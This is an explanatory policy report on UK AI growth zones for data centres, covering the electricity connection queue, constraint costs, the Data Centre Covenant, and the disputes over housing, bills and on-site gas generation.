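# UK AI growth zones: grid priority, planning support and electricity discounts for data centres

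## What an AI growth zone is and why Britain's grid has a queue

An AI growth zone is an area that the UK government has chosen for very large data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence. A zone must normally be able to support at least 500 megawatts (MW) of electrical load, which the law firm Slaughter and May estimates is enough for about two million homes. The government offers developers who build there earlier access to the electricity grid, help with planning permission and, in some regions, a discount on power. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 briefing for members of Parliament, counted five zones.

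Most of the offer is meant to address a shortage of available power. A developer can often build a data centre sooner than it can get the electricity to run it. The industry uses "speed to power" for the time between deciding to build and having enough electricity. *Curate* (2026), a consultation on the connection rules by the energy regulator Ofgem, describes it as a significant constraint on AI infrastructure worldwide. In Britain, the way grid capacity is allocated contributes a good deal to the wait.

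### How a data centre gets its power

Great Britain's electricity system, which is separate from Northern Ireland's, has two kinds of network. The transmission grid carries electricity long distances at high voltage. National Grid owns the transmission lines in England and Wales, while subsidiaries of ScottishPower and SSE own those in southern and northern Scotland respectively. Local distribution grids, run by about half a dozen companies, carry the power on to streets and factories at lower voltages. These network companies are all monopolies, so Ofgem, which is independent of ministers, regulates what they may charge and invest.

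The National Energy System Operator (NESO) is a public body that runs the electricity system minute by minute, keeping supply and demand equal. It also manages the queue for transmission connections, but it owns no lines. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) sets energy policy, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the growth zones until the summer of 2026.

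A developer applies for a grid connection of a given capacity at a specific site. Developers of small data centres apply to the local distribution company, while those planning to use several hundred megawatts usually apply to NESO for a connection to the transmission grid. Large requests at distribution level also go to NESO, because the local company has to ask how they would affect the lines upstream. Engineers then model the new load and list the works it needs, which may be a single transformer or a new substation and a stronger line many miles away. NESO makes an offer with a capacity, a date and a list of works. When the developer signs, the project joins the demand queue, which is made up of all the projects that have an agreement to draw power from the grid but are not yet connected. The developer still has to find finance, planning permission and usually a customer while the network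 company builds its part.

Some of the delay comes from construction, because new lines and substations need land, consents, equipment and crews, all of which are scarce. The rest comes from the queue itself. NESO has to plan as if the projects ahead will be built, so a data centre that will never be built still takes up capacity in its plans, and the next project's date slips to allow for works that the first one seemed to need. NESO's *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026) reports that surveyed developers' connection dates typically fell between 2027 and 2035, and that developers of around 40% of the projects were pressing for power before 2030.

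Ofgem and NESO had already reformed the queue once. Under the new system a project passes through two stages, Gate 1 and Gate 2, and only Gate 2 gives a confirmed date and place. Power stations and batteries have to show that they are ready and that the country needs them under the government's clean power plan. Users of electricity have to show only that they are ready. Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (February 2026) explains that the regulator set no test of need for these users because it did not want to ration demand, given the government's hopes for growth and for electric heating and transport. Ofgem conceded that this had "unintentionally led to what appears to be excessive growth". It expected most of the data centres NESO had then identified to get through Gate 2, so the test was not reducing their number much. The rules also had no way to move an important electricity user up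 the queue.

### A queue larger than the country's peak demand

The demand queue grew from 41 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 MW) in November 2024 to 125 GW by June 2025. Nearly all the growth was at transmission, where the queue rose from 17 GW to 97 GW. The other 29 GW in June 2025 was at distribution (the parts exceed the total because of rounding). For comparison, Ofgem puts Great Britain's peak demand in the winter of 2025/26 at 45 GW.

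Data centres make up about 73 GW of the 125 GW, in some 315 projects. The UK's existing data centres have a capacity of roughly 2 GW, according to Clark and colleagues, so developers have contracts for more than thirty-five times the existing capacity. Forty projects of 500 MW or more make up 43% of the contracted data centre capacity, and another 166 of between 100 and 500 MW make up half. The 58 smallest projects, of up to 50 MW each, make up 2%.

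The data centres in the queue are unlikely to all be built. Ofgem calculated that they would cost £693 billion, about 23% of the UK's annual economic output, at an average of £9.5 million per megawatt. For comparison, it cited a Bloomberg estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

Developers request so much grid capacity because joining the queue has cost little more than the fees for studies and administration, while land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them. A place in the queue therefore works like an option, because the holder can build, sell to someone who will, or do nothing. Some holders are technology companies or established data centre operators. Others are landowners, or "powered land" developers who assemble a site, a permission and a connection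 and then look for a buyer. These developers can hold several sites and make their return by selling one or two. Each extra request makes grid capacity scarcer, which raises the value of a place in the queue and draws in more requests.

The surge grew between May 2024 and August 2025 as projects with at least 9 GW of transmission capacity switched their requests from batteries to data centres. *How the Demand Connections’ reform will impact data centre development*, a note for developers by the law firm Foot Anstey, says they switched because the battery queue had filled up and data centres looked like a more viable use of the same queue position.

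Nobody knows how much of the queue is speculative, meaning projects that hold a place but are unlikely to be built. Ofgem infers "a material volume" from the scale and the incentives, which seems right, but it has not put a figure on it. In the NESO survey, 71 data centre projects totalling 21.6 GW reported that they had made their final investment decision. That is hard to take at face value, because at Ofgem's average cost it would mean about £205 billion of committed money in a country with 2 GW of data centres. NESO cautioned that the answers show what developers intend and do not confirm what they can deliver. Only 32% of the data centres had a customer for their computing, but this is weaker evidence of speculation than it may appear, since many customers will not sign until the site has a firm grid date.

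### Why the official counts differ

Anyone who follows the subject will meet several official totals for the data centres in the queue, and they do not agree.

| Count | Data centres in the queue | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NESO survey, opened November 2025 | 50.8 GW | Transmission only; voluntary replies |
| Ofgem consultation, 29 July 2026 | about 73 GW, 315 projects | Transmission and distribution |
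| Ofgem press statement, 29 July 2026 | at least 80 GW | Basis not given |
| Ofgem analysis, 7 December 2026 | 75.8 GW, 373 projects | The "identified" data centre queue |

The figure rose from 51 to 73 GW mostly because the later count covered more projects. NESO's survey left out projects on the distribution grids and counted only developers who chose to answer. Ofgem's July figure drew on a compulsory request to the transmission projects and on returns collected by the distribution companies. The 80 GW figure is harder to explain. *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers* (Bambridge, 2026) took it from a statement that Ofgem issued on the same day it published the consultation with the lower number. The 73 GW figure is the better one to use, because Ofgem set out its data sources and a breakdown by size.

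Campbell (2026) reports the December count in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*, a release by the campaign group Foxglove. The count has 58 more projects than July's but less than 3 GW more capacity, so either the new projects were mostly small or some large projects had shrunk or left. The "150%" in the title is based on a government figure of 51.5 GW for the UK's winter peak in 2025. Using Ofgem's figure of 45 GW for Great Britain, it would be nearly 170%.

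Estimates of the queue also depend on how projects are classified. NESO's *Transmission Connected Demand* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, put all transmission-connected demand in the queue at only about 20 GW. NESO warned that this figure could change substantially once it had finished categorising projects. A site that began as a battery project and now plans a data centre, for example, can be classified as either.

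In the December analysis, Ofgem found 8.2 GW of data centres due to connect by 2030, a smaller figure that may matter more than any of the totals. It is about four times the capacity now standing, and more than the 6 GW of AI data centres that the government says the country needs by then (HM Treasury, *The Data Centre Covenant*, 2026). Britain therefore has enough planned projects on paper, but a connection date in a contract is a poor guide to which of them will be built, and when.

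### Why location matters: constraint costs

The grid also has a bottleneck between north and south, which explains why the government cares where data centres go. Much of Britain's wind power is in the north and much of its demand is in the south, and the lines between them overheat if they carry too much. When the lines are full, NESO has to change which generators run. It pays some generators to turn down on one side of the bottleneck and others to turn up on the other side, and these payments are called constraint costs.

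In an example from the energy data firm Modo Energy, Scottish wind farms are generating 3 GW for customers further south, but the lines out of Scotland can carry only 2 GW. NESO pays the wind farms to cut their output by 1 GW, which is known as curtailment. The customers in the south still need that gigawatt, so NESO also pays a power station on their side of the bottleneck to produce it. This is usually a gas plant, because gas can run for as long as the constraint lasts, often eight to twelve hours. Electricity customers cover both payments through their bills.

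Replacing the lost wind power with gas costs more than paying wind farms to turn down. In 2025, turning down Scottish wind cost around £350 million and the replacement power cost over £1 billion, according to Modo Energy's *Constraints in Great Britain* (2026). Constraint costs on the transmission grid came to £1.9 billion in 2024/25, and Modo Energy expects them to reach £4–8 billion a year by 2030 without major intervention. NESO also expects them to rise as more wind farms connect in the north and east (*What are constraints payments?*).

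On the same windy night, a 500 MW data centre in Scotland would use half of the stranded wind power, leaving NESO only half as much to turn down. In London, where the Greater London Authority counted about 1 GW of operating data centres in 2025, the same data centre would use none of the stranded power, and the south would need another 500 MW of supply. On a still day, there is no curtailment for either site to reduce. The electricity discount for growth zones is based on this difference between locations. The government would pass on to a data centre part of the money its location saves the system.

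### What makes a place a zone

The idea of growth zones comes from the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025. Formal selection opened on 30 April 2025, with Culham in Oxfordshire already named as the first zone. Regional and local authorities in all four UK nations could apply, as could data centre developers and energy firms, and ministers choose the zones. *Planning Data Centres in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, describes the zones as areas that central government, local authorities and industry identify together.

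*AI Growth Zones* (2025), the UK government's guidance for applicants, sets out the entry conditions. A site had to show access to at least 500 MW by 2030, with a letter confirming a grid agreement or a credible plan to generate its own power. It needed at least 100 acres of land available for building by 2028, and planning permission or a deliverable plan to get it by the same year. Applicants also had to show that they had enough water and the local council's support. The government would favour sites in less congested parts of the grid, but did not make this a requirement.

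The guidance told applicants that the government's ability to speed up power connections was "extremely limited", and that a site was unlikely to be viable if it relied on ministers to bring its connection date forward by much. The first test for a zone was therefore whether it had already largely solved its power problem. But five months later the government was promising to cut the wait by up to five years.

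The five zones are Culham, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Grid connections, planning permission and cheaper electricity each depend on separate rules, so zone status alone does not provide them. The government set out its plans for those rules in November 2025.

### The November 2025 package

DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) promised two new ways for strategic demand projects, which are electricity users the government names as nationally important, to move ahead in the grid queue. Reallocation would offer them capacity freed by a departing project before others in the queue. Reservation would hold a connection point for a project until it was ready. Developers might also build their own high-voltage lines and substations. From April 2027, data centres in eligible zones would get electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour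 in Scotland and smaller discounts in Cumbria and the North East. For England, the paper proposed national planning policy in favour of AI data centres, a team of specialists to help councils, and faster decisions on nationally significant infrastructure projects, which a minister decides under a separate consent process. A new delivery unit would be the single point of contact for investors, and each zone would get up to an initial £5 million for local AI schemes. DSIT estimated that the measures together would bring up to £100 billion of additional investment.

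By December 2026, planning support was the most advanced of these promises. Clark and colleagues report that councils in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres and that developers can opt for a minister's decision, though the policy statement that would guide such decisions was still a draft. On the grid, the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 lets ministers or the regulator, Ofgem, rewrite licences, industry codes and even signed connection agreements, but Ofgem has said that it must consult before it uses the power. In March 2026 the government published its plans for grid priority for consultation, in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*. The electricity discount had not started, and its start date depends on legislation.

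### The change of government

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), and other functions went to an enlarged business department and the culture department. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) contrasts Starmer's emphasis on growth, partly through AI, with Burnham's emphasis on the cost of living, the regions and social care.

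The new government kept the zones. In August, Burnham's ministers announced a £300 million financing package for the Lanarkshire zone and praised the programme in *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (Cabinet Office, 2026). *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reports that the growth minister said in November that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure". The government also introduced a voluntary Data Centre Covenant, which makes extra help conditional on tests on bills, jobs and the environment. That help includes reserved grid connections, according to *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026).

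The main dates so far are these:

- January 2025: the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* proposes growth zones.
- 30 April 2025: the government opens formal selection.
- June 2025: the demand queue reaches 125 GW, three times its size in November 2024.
- September 2025: ministers announce the North East zone, as EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, recounts.
- 13 November 2025: DSIT publishes its package, and a statement to Parliament, UK Parliament's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), adds the North Wales zone.
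- December 2025: the Planning and Infrastructure Act becomes law.
- 13 February 2026: Ofgem asks for views on reforming demand connections.
- March 2026: the government consults on priority for strategic demand projects.
- July 2026: Burnham takes office and breaks up DSIT. On 29 July Ofgem proposes a returnable fee and new deadlines for data centres in the queue.
- 28 October 2026: the Treasury publishes the Data Centre Covenant.
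- 7 December 2026: Ofgem counts 75.8 GW of data centres in the queue, and a parliamentary committee takes evidence on the draft policy statement for data centres.

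## The case for special treatment

The government, data centre developers and the technology industry's trade association make much the same argument for special treatment. They say Britain needs large data centres within its borders, and that developers would build them but cannot get power soon enough. They add that grid capacity is scarce, yet the queue gives it to whoever applied first, at almost no charge. Ministers should therefore, they conclude, decide which projects matter most to the country, connect those first, and steer them to places where the grid has spare capacity. Each step in this argument depends on the one before it, and some steps have better evidence than others.

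### Why Britain would want its own data centres

The government's main reason is security of supply. HM Treasury argues that as AI becomes part of the health service and defence, the UK "cannot rely entirely on infrastructure located overseas". If computing power runs short worldwide, a government with data centres at home has more options than one whose public services rent capacity abroad. The government also wants British firms and people to have a say in how AI develops, and it expects countries that host data centres to have more influence. Clark and colleagues note that the government had already designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024.

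*Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, adds practical reasons for having data centres in the UK. Applications that must respond in real time work better when the computers are close by, and foreign courts might be able to reach sensitive data, such as health records, if a company processes it abroad.

These reasons do not all support the same kind of data centre. Distance matters for a system that controls machinery, but much less for training a model or for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. The legal protection depends on the data centre's owner as well as its location, because American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold in other countries. The argument from supply is the strongest, because in a shortage British ministers could make demands of a data centre in Lanarkshire that they could not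 make of one in Virginia. But they would need the legal power or a contract to do so, and a data centre in Britain rented entirely to foreign customers would not help the health service by itself.

### Where the 6 GW comes from

The government wants 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, about three times the capacity of all Britain's existing data centres. HM Treasury says this is the amount required to "remain in the conversation internationally" and to have secure access to AI models locally, but it gives no calculation, range or list of assumptions. This makes the figure look more like a policy target than a forecast of demand, and a market study could not establish how much capacity a country needs to stay internationally relevant.

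NESO's long-term scenarios offer a rough check on the government's figure. A source at NESO told Alexander that the scenarios show data centres across Great Britain reaching around 4 to 6 GW of connected capacity by 2030, and 6 to 15 GW by 2050. The government's figure is at the top of the 2030 range, but it covers only AI data centres, while the source described the scenarios as covering data centres in general. If the existing 2 GW continues its present work, 6 GW of AI capacity would bring the total to about 8 GW, well above the range. Clark and colleagues leave out the word "AI" and give the need as around 6 GW of data centre capacity, which would mean building only 4 GW more. The two readings differ by 2 GW, or four growth zones of the minimum size.

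Customers also may not want this much computing in Britain. City AM's *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (2026) reports a Science Works analysis that found only 13% of planned capacity was under construction and more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, said that "demand for UK compute might be low too". The missing tenants are weak evidence of low demand while so many sites lack a firm grid date. Still, the case for 6 GW rests far more on what ministers think the country should have than on orders customers have placed.

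### Power as the main obstacle

Developers complain about both the wait for electricity and its price. *Powering Digital Infrastructure* (2026), a report by the technology trade association techUK, describes connection times of up to eight years, often with little certainty about the date and little openness about how network companies make decisions. City AM reported that Microsoft withdrew from a planned AI data centre in Essex with the British startup Nscale after delays in securing power threatened the timetable.

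AI also makes the problem larger because the new sites are much bigger than the old ones. Adam Eaton, chief executive of VIRTUS, told a parliamentary committee that his company was the UK's largest data centre operator, with 13 sites and close to 225 MW of installed computing. A single growth zone must normally be able to support more than twice that capacity.

Powering a data centre costs more in the UK than in other European markets and four times as much as in the United States, according to the Social Market Foundation, a think tank cited by Clark and colleagues. techUK cites a 2025 analysis that also put British electricity prices for data centres at four times American prices, and about 46% above the median of 31 countries in the International Energy Agency, whose members are mostly rich economies.

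The two ratios imply that the median country pays about 2.7 times the American price (4 divided by 1.46). Much of Britain's gap with the United States therefore comes from unusually cheap American power, which most other rich countries cannot match either. British policy can do more about the 46% gap with the median country. techUK blames Britain's high prices largely on rises in network costs and in policy costs, the levies on bills that pay for government schemes. A comparison of wholesale prices alone, which exclude levies and network charges, would therefore probably show a smaller gap.

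The growth zone discount would not close a fourfold gap between British and American power prices. The top discount of £24 per megawatt-hour would cancel the difference only if British data centres paid £32 and American ones £8, which is a small fraction of any realistic price. For a developer comparing Britain with Texas, the earlier grid connection is probably worth more than the discount. The length of the connection queue does not show that developers will accept British prices, because joining it costs so little.

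### Why ministers would choose

Ministers blame the queue for grid connections for much of the delay. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, said it "has grown exponentially due to speculative applications", according to the energy technology company GridBeyond. In its March 2026 consultation, the UK government argued that long lead times for new lines and an overwhelmed connections process were holding back too many projects "vital to national priorities". These include factories, housing developments and hydrogen plants as well as data centres. The government expects electricity demand to more than double by 2050.

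The fee and deadlines that Ofgem proposed in July 2026 for projects in the grid queue should drive out some developers who do not intend to build, but the remaining projects would still connect roughly in the order they applied. Charging more, or auctioning places, would favour the developers who could pay most, and their projects might not be the ones that benefit the country most. A data centre's owner may never be paid for keeping some computing available for the health service in an emergency, or for using Scottish wind power that the grid cannot carry elsewhere. Wholesale electricity costs the same everywhere in Great Britain, so developers have little reason to build where there is spare power.

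This is the best argument for letting the state choose, and NESO, the system operator, agrees with the part about location. At a conference in May, its head, Fintan Slye, invited developers who wanted to build in Scotland to talk to him, saying "It is actually helpful to the system to do that." NESO then said that up to 20% of future data centre demand could be in Scotland. A NESO source later told Alexander that the 20% was not a forecast, a target or an allocation. As a yardstick, though, a fifth of NESO's 2030 range would be roughly 1 GW, while Alexander counts at least 6 GW of prospective data centres in Scotland. Somebody would probably have to choose among the projects even in the region where new demand helps the system most.

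The government and techUK also argue that data centres could lower other people's bills. Much of the cost of the grid is fixed, so more users means a smaller share for each. As an illustration in round numbers, suppose that the grid costs £10 billion a year and customers use 250 million megawatt-hours, or £40 per megawatt-hour. If data centres use another 25 million without requiring new infrastructure, the charge falls to about £36. If serving them takes an extra £1 billion a year of lines and substations, the charge stays at £40 and other customers save nothing. The saving therefore depends on putting data centres where the grid already has room. HM Treasury says only that they "may help" to spread the costs. techUK also cites modelling by the consultancy Aurora Energy Research, which suggests that data centre growth could provide a market for up to 19 GW of renewable power by 2035.

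The industry's case is not quite the same as the government's, however. techUK calls for "a more strategic approach to allocating capacity", but none of its five main recommendations asks ministers to pick projects. The first is for Ofgem and NESO to set fuller tests of readiness at Gate 2, to weed out speculation. The others are:

- reform of the levies on electricity bills;
- more openness from the network companies about the queue;
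- a role for private companies in building, financing and operating transmission equipment;
- help for data centres to sign long-term contracts with wind and solar farms, including credit insurance backed by the government.

All of these would help data centres in general, including those that ministers had not favoured. A trade association whose members compete for the same capacity has a reason to prefer general rules. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, would give ministers a larger role. Its paper *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* proposes that they use their power to take over planning decisions on high-investment data centres from councils. It also recommends rules that let data centres generate power on site and use the grid flexibly.

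Ministers have so far chosen projects through the Connections Accelerator Service, a government scheme for important electricity users. According to Foot Anstey, a government department, a mayoral authority or a devolved government nominates a project, and officials assess it against economic and social criteria. The firm expects the selection to become part of an overarching government plan. The consultation that Foot Anstey describes defines a strategic demand project as a "Government-identified demand Project" eligible for priority, which is circular because it makes a project strategic if the government says it is.

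### The Data Centre Covenant

The chancellor, John Healey, announced the Data Centre Covenant, a policy paper with no legal force of its own, with his Budget on 28 October 2026. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, the government called it "a clear offer" of faster and more certain delivery of the data centres the country needs, in return for responsible development that benefits communities. HM Treasury encourages all data centres to meet the covenant's five tests, and strategic ones must meet them to get extra government help. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog summary of the policy paper, covers both the tests and the help.

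| Test | What the government asks for | What anyone could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lower electricity bills | Data centres cover the energy costs they create and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request | No figure |
| Local communities | Strategic sites agree a Local Benefit Plan with "substantial investment" | Linked to the size of the site, at no stated rate |
| Environment | Efficient use of energy, little use of public water, and reuse of waste heat where a viable local user exists | Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or better for new sites; annual reports from strategic sites |
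| Jobs and suppliers | Local jobs, paid apprenticeships and British suppliers; the most important sites also support British AI hardware | No figure |
| Security | Secure computing for the health service and other public services, work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and joint exercises with government | No figure |

Power Usage Effectiveness, the only numerical standard in the tests, is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A perfect score would be 1. At 1.3, every 100 MW of computing needs another 30 MW for cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment, so a site drawing 500 MW would have about 385 MW for its computers. The ratio measures waste and doesn't limit how much electricity a site uses or where the power comes from. The government asks only that new sites be "designed to achieve" 1.3, and it requires only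 strategic sites to publish the annual reports that would show whether they achieve it in use.

Under the same test, data centres are expected to save public water, for example with closed-loop systems that reuse it. This can make the efficiency target harder to meet, because the cooling methods that use the least water often use more electricity. Matt Evans, an industry witness, told a UK Parliament committee that there was loosely a trade-off between water and electricity use, though it was narrowing.

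The Local Benefit Plan adds to what developers already contribute. Under Section 106 agreements, they promise a council money or works as part of a planning permission, and many councils also charge a Community Infrastructure Levy on new buildings. HM Treasury requires strategic developers to make further contributions to local priorities such as transport, parks and town centres.

In return, the government has promised a Ministerial Control Centre to push chosen projects through. The minister for AI would chair it, with support from a junior Treasury minister and ministers from DESNZ. The government says the centre will "use the power of the state to accelerate time to power", in words that Alexander quotes. Bot Mutiny lists four kinds of help for sites with "sufficient strategic value":

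- The government would reserve grid connections for them and reallocate capacity that other projects give up, using its powers under the Planning and Infrastructure Act.
- It would work with NESO and the network companies to find places where capacity may be available before 2030.
- It would help strategic data centres take over connection contracts that other data centres hold for dates before 2030.
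- It would let a few of them generate their own power on site until the grid connection is ready.

The third item could be the quickest, since it uses connections that already have early dates. But if the current holders are allowed to charge for handing over a contract, some of the speculators whom ministers blame for the queue would make the profit they were hoping for.

The government would allow the fourth measure only for "exceptionally strategic" projects, where the other measures could not secure capacity in time, and on conditions such as energy security. This may often mean gas turbines. Gabbatiss, Lempriere and Evans (2026) write in *UK budget 2026* that the government plans strict environmental rules for new data centres but has not ruled out on-site fossil-fuel generation. Developers near Slough and Cardiff, and in Buckinghamshire and Bedfordshire, were already considering on-site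 gas turbines, according to BBC reporting that Alexander cites.

All of this was still a promise in late 2026. The government had not defined "strategic", and said it would do so and set out some additional criteria "in due course". Developers in growth zones therefore could not be sure of qualifying, although the government had treated zone projects as candidates for priority since 2025. The tests also don't define a fair share of energy costs or how large an investment must be to count as substantial. Bot Mutiny found no penalty for failing a test.

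### The dispute over its force

Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres there, told Alexander that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth" and would "throw our climate commitments under the bus". Other campaigners had been worried before the government published it. In August, ministers responded to a Green Party call to "put the brakes" on new data centres by agreeing that there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech". Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove replied that Big Tech would get exactly that without urgent action (Hegarty (2026), *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call to “put the brakes”*).

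A government spokesperson told Alexander that ministers "firmly expect" data centres to use clean, home-grown power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". If the exceptions stay rare, this answers the point about gas, but not the complaint about enforcement. The covenant provides a better reply to that complaint, because it lets the government refuse help to a developer who fails the tests. For a project facing years in the queue, losing an early connection could hurt more than a fine. HM Treasury also points out that existing law on water, noise, air quality and pollution still applies to every data centre, whether or not its owner follows the covenant.

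The threat works only on developers who need the help. Data centres already due to connect by 2030 total more than the 6 GW the government wants. A developer with planning permission and an early connection date loses nothing by ignoring the tests. The threat also weakens once a strategic site is connected, because the government has then given the main thing it had to offer.

Relying on promises made at the planning stage can also expose a developer to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in the UK* (2026) cites a recent court challenge in Buckinghamshire and warns developers about relying on voluntary environmental commitments in place of an environmental impact assessment and enforceable planning conditions. The assessment is a formal study of a project's likely effects, which the planning authority must consider before it decides. A court can quash the permission if it finds that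 the authority should have required an assessment. A developer who treats meeting the covenant's environmental test as enough could therefore lose the right to build.

Jones is largely right about the covenant as it stands, but ministers could still make it enforceable by writing the tests into grid connection agreements, and planning authorities could turn local promises into binding Section 106 agreements. Developers might welcome some of this, because the vagueness is a problem for them as well as for campaigners. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* said that uncertainty over the conditions could complicate investment decisions, even though faster connections might help development go ahead.

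## The case against special treatment

Opponents of the zones want different things. House builders want priority for homes as well, some economists don't want ministers to choose who gets special treatment, and environmental and anti-corruption campaigners want new approvals to stop until the government has written stricter rules. Even the most hostile groups mostly ask for a pause rather than a permanent ban.

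### Homes and the West London shortage

New housing estates and data centres need capacity on the same grid. The Home Builders Federation, a trade body, objected when the government published its plans for grid priority in March 2026. Its executive director, Steve Turner, warned that leaving housing out "risks becoming an effective moratorium on new homes" wherever the grid is already short of capacity. Eastern Eye, which relayed his remarks second-hand, listed AI infrastructure, vehicle charging and factories giving up fossil fuels as projects that could qualify. It did not list housing, although the government's consultation had named it among the projects held back by the queue for grid connections. The government had only proposed letting data centres jump the queue, as the law firm CMS's *Grid Crunch* (2026) makes clear, but Kobie (2026) wrote that they had already received authority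 to do so.

West London has already shown what can happen when data centres claim grid capacity before homes do. In April 2022, developers of affordable housing told the Greater London Authority (GLA) that the local network company, SSEN, was quoting them connection dates in the 2030s. The problem was confined to Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow. Data centre operators had rushed there to be near the fibre-optic cables that follow the M4 motorway and then cross the Atlantic. According to the GLA's *West London Electrical Capacity Constraints*, their requests had used up SSEN's remaining capacity in the area for the rest of the decade. E&T reported that the network companies' trade body also blamed batteries.

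An early report, Electrical Review's *Electricity shortages could halt new housing in West London until 2035*, quoted the federation's policy director, David O'Leary, as saying of developments with 25 or more homes that "you just can't build them". By November 2022, 19 developments with about 5,300 homes were waiting for a connection, according to UK Property Forums.

The Greater London Authority (GLA)'s *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* (2025) reports that stalled sites with permission for at least 11,690 homes had found a way to connect by February 2025, close to all the stalled homes the GLA knew of. Of the 74 developments the GLA had worked with since 2022, 56 had a confirmed connection point. Of the other 18, ten had no planning permission, seven had permission but were not ready to apply for a connection, and one was ready to build but still looking for all the power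 it needed. The London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025) says that over 12,000 homes "were connected" by early 2025, but the GLA was counting homes with a connection secured, and builders may not have finished many of them.

SSEN found the capacity without waiting for new lines. It let developments take their supply in yearly steps as residents moved in. It also found customers with unused capacity, whose buildings had filled more slowly than expected or who had never made the planned investment, and offered that capacity to others in the queue. All 34 developers on a list supplied by the GLA got capacity or an earlier date. SSEN also tried paying existing users to cut their demand at busy times, but both bidding rounds in 2024 brought in less than it wanted. The larger works on the transmission grid are not due to finish until 2037.

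The shortage therefore delayed thousands of homes, some probably by two years or more, but it did not stop house building for a decade. The GLA's figures may understate the damage, since they leave out developments that builders never proposed because of the warnings.

Homes also need little capacity compared with data centres. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, equates a typical 50 MW data centre with 5,000 to 10,000 homes, or 5 to 10 kilowatts per home. On that basis, all 11,690 stalled homes needed roughly 60 to 120 MW, at most a quarter as much as the smallest growth zone. Slaughter and May's estimate of two million homes for 500 MW gives only a quarter of a kilowatt per home because it reflects average use, while a network has to meet the evening peak. Ministers could keep the zones and still reserve some capacity for housing, taking little from the data centre programme.

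The government can fairly reply that West London's data centres had no special priority. They got their capacity by applying first, under rules that ministers now want to change. None of the five zones is in West London, so they could free grid capacity there for homes if they draw data centres away from the M4. But ministers have not limited strategic status to the zones, and a favoured project in a crowded area would cause the same problem for builders. The energy minister told MPs in March 2026 that network operators in West London had used "innovative measures" to help developments connect, according to Westminster Brief. That is true, but much of the help came from unused capacity, which SSEN can allocate only once.

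The federation's objection would largely disappear if homes had priority too. The London Assembly's planning committee also accepts data centres. It wants the government to give them their own category in planning law, so that councils can plan for their power use, and a policy on them in the next London Plan, the mayor's planning strategy.

Households also have a complaint about fairness. All electricity customers pay constraint costs, so critics ask why the saving from a data centre in Scotland should go to its owner and not to everyone. If the saving is smaller than the discount, other customers could pay the difference. They could also pay for lines built for data centres that close early or never open. The Scottish Greens have published an estimate of what this might add to bills. These critics could accept the zones if data centres paid their full costs, the alternative Kobie draws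 from the United States.

### Running on gas while the grid catches up

Developers who must wait years for grid power may decide to generate their own. Ofgem has counted about 117 active cases and enquiries about connecting data centres to the gas network, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The developers would burn the gas in private power stations beside their data centres until they got a grid connection. Many of these cases and enquiries may never lead to a gas connection, since an enquiry costs little.

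A site's emissions depend on how much power it uses and for how long. Alexander reports NESO scenarios for 2050 in which 6 to 15 GW of data centres use 30 to 71 million megawatt-hours a year, which implies that they run at about 55% of their maximum power on average. At that rate, a 500 MW site would use 2.4 million megawatt-hours a year. If the power came from an efficient gas plant, which emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the site would emit about a million tonnes a year, or about 0.25% of the UK's total. If all 6 GW of the government's target ran on gas, the share would be about 3%. Nobody is proposing that, but it gives an upper limit on the emissions from meeting the target.

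Action to Protect Rural Scotland fears that Britain will follow Ireland, where data centres' share of electricity use rose from around 15% in 2021 to 23% by 2025. Paul Murphy, a left-wing member of the Irish parliament, said data centres had taken "every extra bit of renewable capacity" since 2017. When demand grows as fast as wind and solar power, a country can build many wind farms and still burn as much gas as before. A temporary halt to new data centre connections around Dublin pushed some operators to build sites that run on their own gas turbines. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland complained that the UK "is rolling out the red carpet" while other countries are cracking down.

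The Irish case can also support the government. The operators near Dublin turned to gas because they could not get a grid connection, and British growth zones are meant to provide one sooner. Two developments in west London had also planned to rely more on temporary generators while they waited for power, and the GLA calculates that helping them to connect avoided about 7,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An early connection probably lowers the emissions of a data centre that would be built anyway. But if a data centre is built only because of government help, it adds demand to a grid that still burns gas, although in Scotland some of its power would come from wind that the grid now wastes.

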